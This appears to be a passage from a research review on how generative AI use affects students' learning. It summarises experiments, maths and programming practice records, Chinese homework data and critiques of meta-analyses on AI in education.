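*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) gave students the same amount of help but made some of them take longer to accept it. Students in a data science course wrote a short proposal, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight changes to each one. The researchers had told it to make four of them bad, for example by inventing a theory with fake references or recommending irrelevant data. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half only had to accept or reject each suggestion, and the others also had to write a brief reason.

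Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, while the other students accepted 65%. They also accepted slightly more of the good ones (86% compared with 81%), though that difference could be chance. So they were judging the suggestions better, not just becoming more suspicious of all of them.

Among students who didn't simply accept everything, the typical decision time was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without. With reasons, the average student accepted one fewer of the four bad suggestions. That is worthwhile for three extra minutes when half the suggestions are bad, but the researchers chose that proportion so that mistakes would show up. If only one suggestion in ten were bad and students judged them equally well, avoiding each bad suggestion would take about 15 extra minutes.

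Many students gave weak reasons, such as "worth adding", and some rejected the invented theory only because it contradicted their argument, without noticing that it was false. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. Tao and colleagues didn't mark the revised proposals or test the students later, so they found better decisions at the time but didn't measure lasting skill.

### Speed now and skill later

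When learners spend time thinking before they ask AI, productivity studies measure a smaller time saving. Suppose a trainee takes 60 minutes to write a memo alone. The memo takes 25 minutes if a chatbot drafts it, a saving of 58%, and 50 minutes if the trainee drafts it and then asks the chatbot for criticism, a saving of 17%. Drafting first therefore takes 25 minutes longer per memo, or more than 10 hours over 25 memos. The extra time is worthwhile if the trainee's better writing and judgment later save more time than that, or prevent mistakes that would take as long to fix.

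The experiments provide more evidence about how much immediate gain people lose when AI help is limited than about how they benefit later. The loss ranged from nothing, for the Turkish students who got hints instead of answers, to the whole gain in Wong and Qiu's experiment. It depends heavily on the deadline. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people with 10 minutes and early access to AI scored about two thirds as much as people with 30 minutes and no AI. Someone who needs a passable essay quickly would reasonably choose early access, even if they remember less of what they read.

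Some researchers didn't measure the benefit, and the others used test scores or the quality of a later task, so nobody can yet compare it with the minutes spent. The benefit is especially uncertain for writing, since Meyer's students wrote no better on a new topic. It also depends on how often people will have to work without AI, or judge its output, in the future. At work, the employer pays for the extra time spent on memos, but the trainee may take the skill to another job.

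Given the choice, learners may also not choose the slower version. In the analytics courses, students rated the guided chatbot more useful than the ordinary one but used the ordinary one 12.9% more often, according to *The Answer Machine*. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most of the people with AI asked it directly for the answers. In a trial, the researchers decide which chatbot people get, but a student at home who gets a hint can open another chatbot and ask for the answer.

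## Learning records from before and after chatbots

Most of the experiments that tested people without AI lasted between twenty minutes and three months. Students have had chatbots since late 2022, and a small loss in learning each week could add up over that time. To look for such losses, researchers use records that schools and websites were already keeping before ChatGPT came out. The students in these records were not randomly assigned to use AI, so researchers need another way to separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that changed in those years.

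### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues did this for mathematics in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, using records from ALEKS, an online platform where more than four million students a year practise maths and take tests. The practice data cover 3.2 million attempts between mid-2015 and mid-2025, by students from Grade 5 (about age 10) to college.

The researchers compared two kinds of problem. A word problem, such as one about mixing two liquids, is all text, so a student can copy it into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. In a graph problem, the student reads a plot and moves parts of it on the screen, so there is nothing to copy. One researcher sorted 100 problems by hand. An AI model, which agreed with the researcher on 86 of those, sorted the rest.

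Before ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems had been rising slightly compared with graph problems. Afterwards it fell further every quarter among older students, while the time on graph problems stayed about the same. These are the changes after eleven quarters:

| Students | Time on word problems, relative to graph problems | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | 1% less | 9% less to 7% more |
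| Middle school | 9% less | 3% to 15% less |
| High school | 31% less | 25% to 37% less |
| College | 27% less | 19% to 34% less |

These figures could arise even if only some students worked faster. If pasting a problem into a chatbot takes a tenth of the usual time, the college result would require only about one word problem in seven to have gone to a chatbot. The share is this small because the researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times a lot of weight.

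The second step was to compare supervised and unsupervised test answers. More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to decide which maths course a new student may take. Some students sit it at a supervised testing centre and others at home. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems in about 7.7 million unsupervised answers, but didn't change in about 4.5 million supervised ones. If students had become quicker at word problems, they would have been quicker under supervision too.

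Finally, the researchers compared how often students answered correctly. The test normally picks questions to suit each student, which would distort the comparison, so they used only the one question in 30 that the software assigns at random. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% compared with graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% chance to about 74%.

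### Why the extra comparisons help

A before-and-after comparison would attribute every change since 2022 to ChatGPT. Suppose word problems used to take ten minutes and now take seven, a fall of 30%. If the time for graph problems also fell from ten minutes to nine, perhaps because the website got faster, then part of the 30% had nothing to do with AI. Comparing seven minutes with nine instead of ten leaves a fall of 22%. This also removes the effect of anything else that changes the time for both kinds of problem by the same proportion, such as a year group with weaker maths after the pandemic.

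Some changes could affect only word problems. For example, students who read less well after school closures would struggle more with a paragraph of text than with a plot. But poor reading should also affect supervised tests, and the time students spent on word problems fell only when they were unsupervised.

This argument is stronger for study time than for knowledge. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could make scores fall on supervised tests while they rise on unsupervised ones. But the rise mainly suggests that students use AI during unsupervised tests, and the fall could have a separate cause, since a generation of students could both read less well and cheat more. The gap between the two kinds of problem was steady in the two years of supervised results before ChatGPT, which makes a slow decline in reading less likely, though there are few answers from that period.

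The mix of students taking supervised tests may also have changed, perhaps because colleges responded to ChatGPT by supervising more students. That would distort the result only if the newly supervised students were worse at word problems in particular, for instance because more of them were still learning English.

The estimated loss of knowledge is also much less precise than the estimated fall in study time. It is based on 6,698 answers, and the uncertainty range runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds of a correct answer. When the researchers assumed a sudden drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a gradual one, they estimated an 18% fall, which just missed the usual 5% significance level. The practice and test records also come from different groups of students, and nobody observed who used AI, so it is impossible to check whether students who pasted answers in practice went on to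 get test questions wrong.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The company might benefit from a finding that favours its interactive problems, though the same finding makes its unsupervised tests look unreliable.

Despite these weaknesses, this is the clearest case in which the time students saved was time they would have spent practicing. A study that only timed college students and marked their homework would have found that they finished word problems 27% sooner with better answers. But this evidence is about mathematics, not writing. A student can paste in the answer to a word problem without understanding any of it, while someone who edits a chatbot's essay has at least read about the subject.

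### Homework in Chinese schools

A second long record covers school homework in general. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, describes a study by Strömberg, Lei and Wu of about 27,000 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. About 80% of them started using generative AI between 2023 and 2025. After five months, about half of these users were having AI do all their homework.

The students took monthly closed-book tests and the national exams that decide which high school or college they can enter. According to Riley, performance on the high school entrance exam had fallen by 24% by June 2025, more than the 17% loss among the Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot.

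These students chose whether and when to start using AI, and a student might have given up on homework because they were already falling behind. Monthly tests let researchers check whether a student's marks were falling before the AI use began. But the tests can't rule out a cause that arose at the same time, such as a family crisis that led a student to stop both doing homework and revising.

### Programmers' practice histories

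Yao studied programmers who practise voluntarily and for years on Codeforces, a website with practice problems and contests. They practise unsupervised and can use AI as they like. Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and matched 2,480 of them to the entry lists of two international competitions, one for university teams (ICPC) and one for school students (IOI). Contestants in both must first qualify, and they compete under supervision without AI.

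The website doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people submit solutions. Someone who writes their own program often submits it several times, fixing mistakes in between, while AI-written code often works the first time. Yao combined three habits into one score: solving problems on the first attempt, needing few attempts per problem, and rarely retrying within half an hour of a failure.

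Codeforces gives its users ratings, as in chess, based on their contest results. Among 5,283 active users who weren't on the competition lists, those with a score one SD higher after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points. That is about 6% of the average gain among all active users, which was 300 points, but only about 0.04 SD of ratings. Among the 1,407 active users who were on the lists, Yao found no reliable link between the score and rating gains.

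The ICPC results were the opposite. Contestants who started competing after GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, came out in 2021 did slightly better if their habits had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with 0.16 more problems solved by the contestant's team, compared with an average of 4.8. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which keep out people who let AI do their practice and leave those who used it to practise better.

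If that explanation is right, the ICPC result can't tell us how AI affects programmers in general. Suppose 100 people start practising with AI, and 90 learn less than they would have while 10 learn more. If only those 10 qualify, a study of the contestants will find that AI helped all of them.

Selection also affects the comparison of ratings. Yao could measure habits only for people who kept practising, which cut the sample from 10,419 to 6,690. Users on the competition lists dropped out more often than the others (43% compared with 34%). To allow for this uneven dropout, Yao calculated Lee bounds, as Noy and Zhang did. With these bounds, the difference between the two groups for each unit on the score could be anywhere from almost zero to 12 rating points.

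The score may not measure AI use well either. Programmers who started competing in 2019 or 2020, before Copilot, had much the same habits as later entrants at the same stage of their careers. The habits of the newest and oldest entrants also differed most on hard problems, which AI handled badly, and not at all on the easiest ones. Yao reports both facts and describes the change in habits without attributing it to AI. The ratings also come from unsupervised contests, where Codeforces doesn't enforce the AI ban it introduced in September 2024. The ICPC results don't have that problem but include only 67 contestants from the newest group.

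Long-term records can also point to gains from technology. Yao cites research finding that training with computers raised chess players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find every move, whereas a chatbot can do the writing for the person practising.

### Pooled results that count assisted work as learning

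Another way to get beyond single experiments is to average many of them. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues did this for programming in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, which covers 23 studies published up to 2025:

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect in SDs | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 14 | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| Learning, all studies | 10 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
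| Learning, students had AI in the exam | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Learning, students had no AI in the exam | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The productivity figure combines settings with very different results. The average effect was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two was clearly different from zero. The researchers also report that the average stayed stable as they added newer studies, and take this as a sign that better models may not be what drives the gains. But each new study is averaged with all the earlier ones, so a recent improvement could easily go unnoticed.

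The pooled learning effect of 0.14 SD isn't distinguishable from zero, and it mixes performance with and without AI. It is roughly a weighted average of 0.76 SD with AI and −0.06 SD without, with a quarter of the weight on the first. Equal weights would have raised the pooled effect to 0.35 SD without anyone learning more.

The best-known pooled estimates of ChatGPT's effect in education are 0.70 standard deviations, from Deng and colleagues, and 0.87, from Wang and Fan. In *ChatGPT in education*, a published reply to Deng and colleagues, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the underlying studies describe only loosely how ChatGPT was used, compare it with an unsuitable or unclear alternative, and measure outcomes that may have little to do with lasting learning. They conclude that nobody can yet confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT, and that the pooled effect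 could be too low or too high.

Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, re-examined the studies behind both figures. They checked whether students with and without ChatGPT were taught the same way, had the same practice with the kind of test they took, and studied for the same amount of time. In many studies, something besides ChatGPT differed between the groups, and others gave too little information to tell. Suppose one class gets feedback from ChatGPT on three drafts of an essay, while another hands in a single draft and gets no feedback. The first class may well improve more, but a teacher's comments on three drafts might have helped just as much.

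Averaging more studies doesn't remove a flaw that most of them share, and it makes the result look more certain than it is. In a critique published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, the researcher Tuomi argues that the studies also differ too much for one average to mean anything. Tuomi adds that Wang and Fan copied the search terms of the other meta-analysis, including a spelling mistake.

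The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026 because discrepancies had reduced the editors' confidence in its results. The problem goes well beyond these two papers. Barshay's *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in peer-reviewed research. All 39 meta-analyses in the audit found that AI helps learning, but they aren't 39 separate confirmations if they pool many of the same studies.

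Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of research relevant to schools, used a stricter standard and included only studies that could test cause and effect. Only 52 of 1,686 papers, or about 3%, met it, according to Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) in Education Week. Many of the other papers presumably had a different purpose, such as describing how students use AI. The November review found that students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

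The number of usable studies is growing quickly. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 for an edition from earlier in the year. They reported that students wrote better with AI and that results were mixed once students had to work alone. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, and the reviewers warn against applying the findings to American schools in general.

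### No comparable record for writing

No published study appears to have followed writing skill over years the way the ALEKS study followed maths. The Chinese exams cover much more than writing. Companies' activity logs, such as those from the Copilot trial, show how long people spend on documents, but they don't measure the quality of the text or what its author could write alone.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* summarises the closest study to a before-and-after comparison, which covered 70 undergraduates and was by Rismanchian and a different group of colleagues. About 20% of the students relied heavily on chatbots for all their written assignments in a philosophy course. More than half of those who clearly used AI denied it, so a survey would have missed much of this use. The summary includes no results from before ChatGPT and no later test of the students' own writing.

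Building a longer record would be harder for writing than for maths. A word problem from 2016 has the same right answer in 2026, but examiners' standards for essays can drift, so the same people would need to mark a mix of old and new essays without knowing the dates. Researchers would also need an equivalent of the graph problem, a kind of writing that chatbots can't easily do, and few kinds are left. Universities that kept both coursework and supervised exam essays from before 2022 could at least compare how marks for the two have changed. If coursework marks rose while exam marks fell, that would resemble the pattern in the ALEKS tests.
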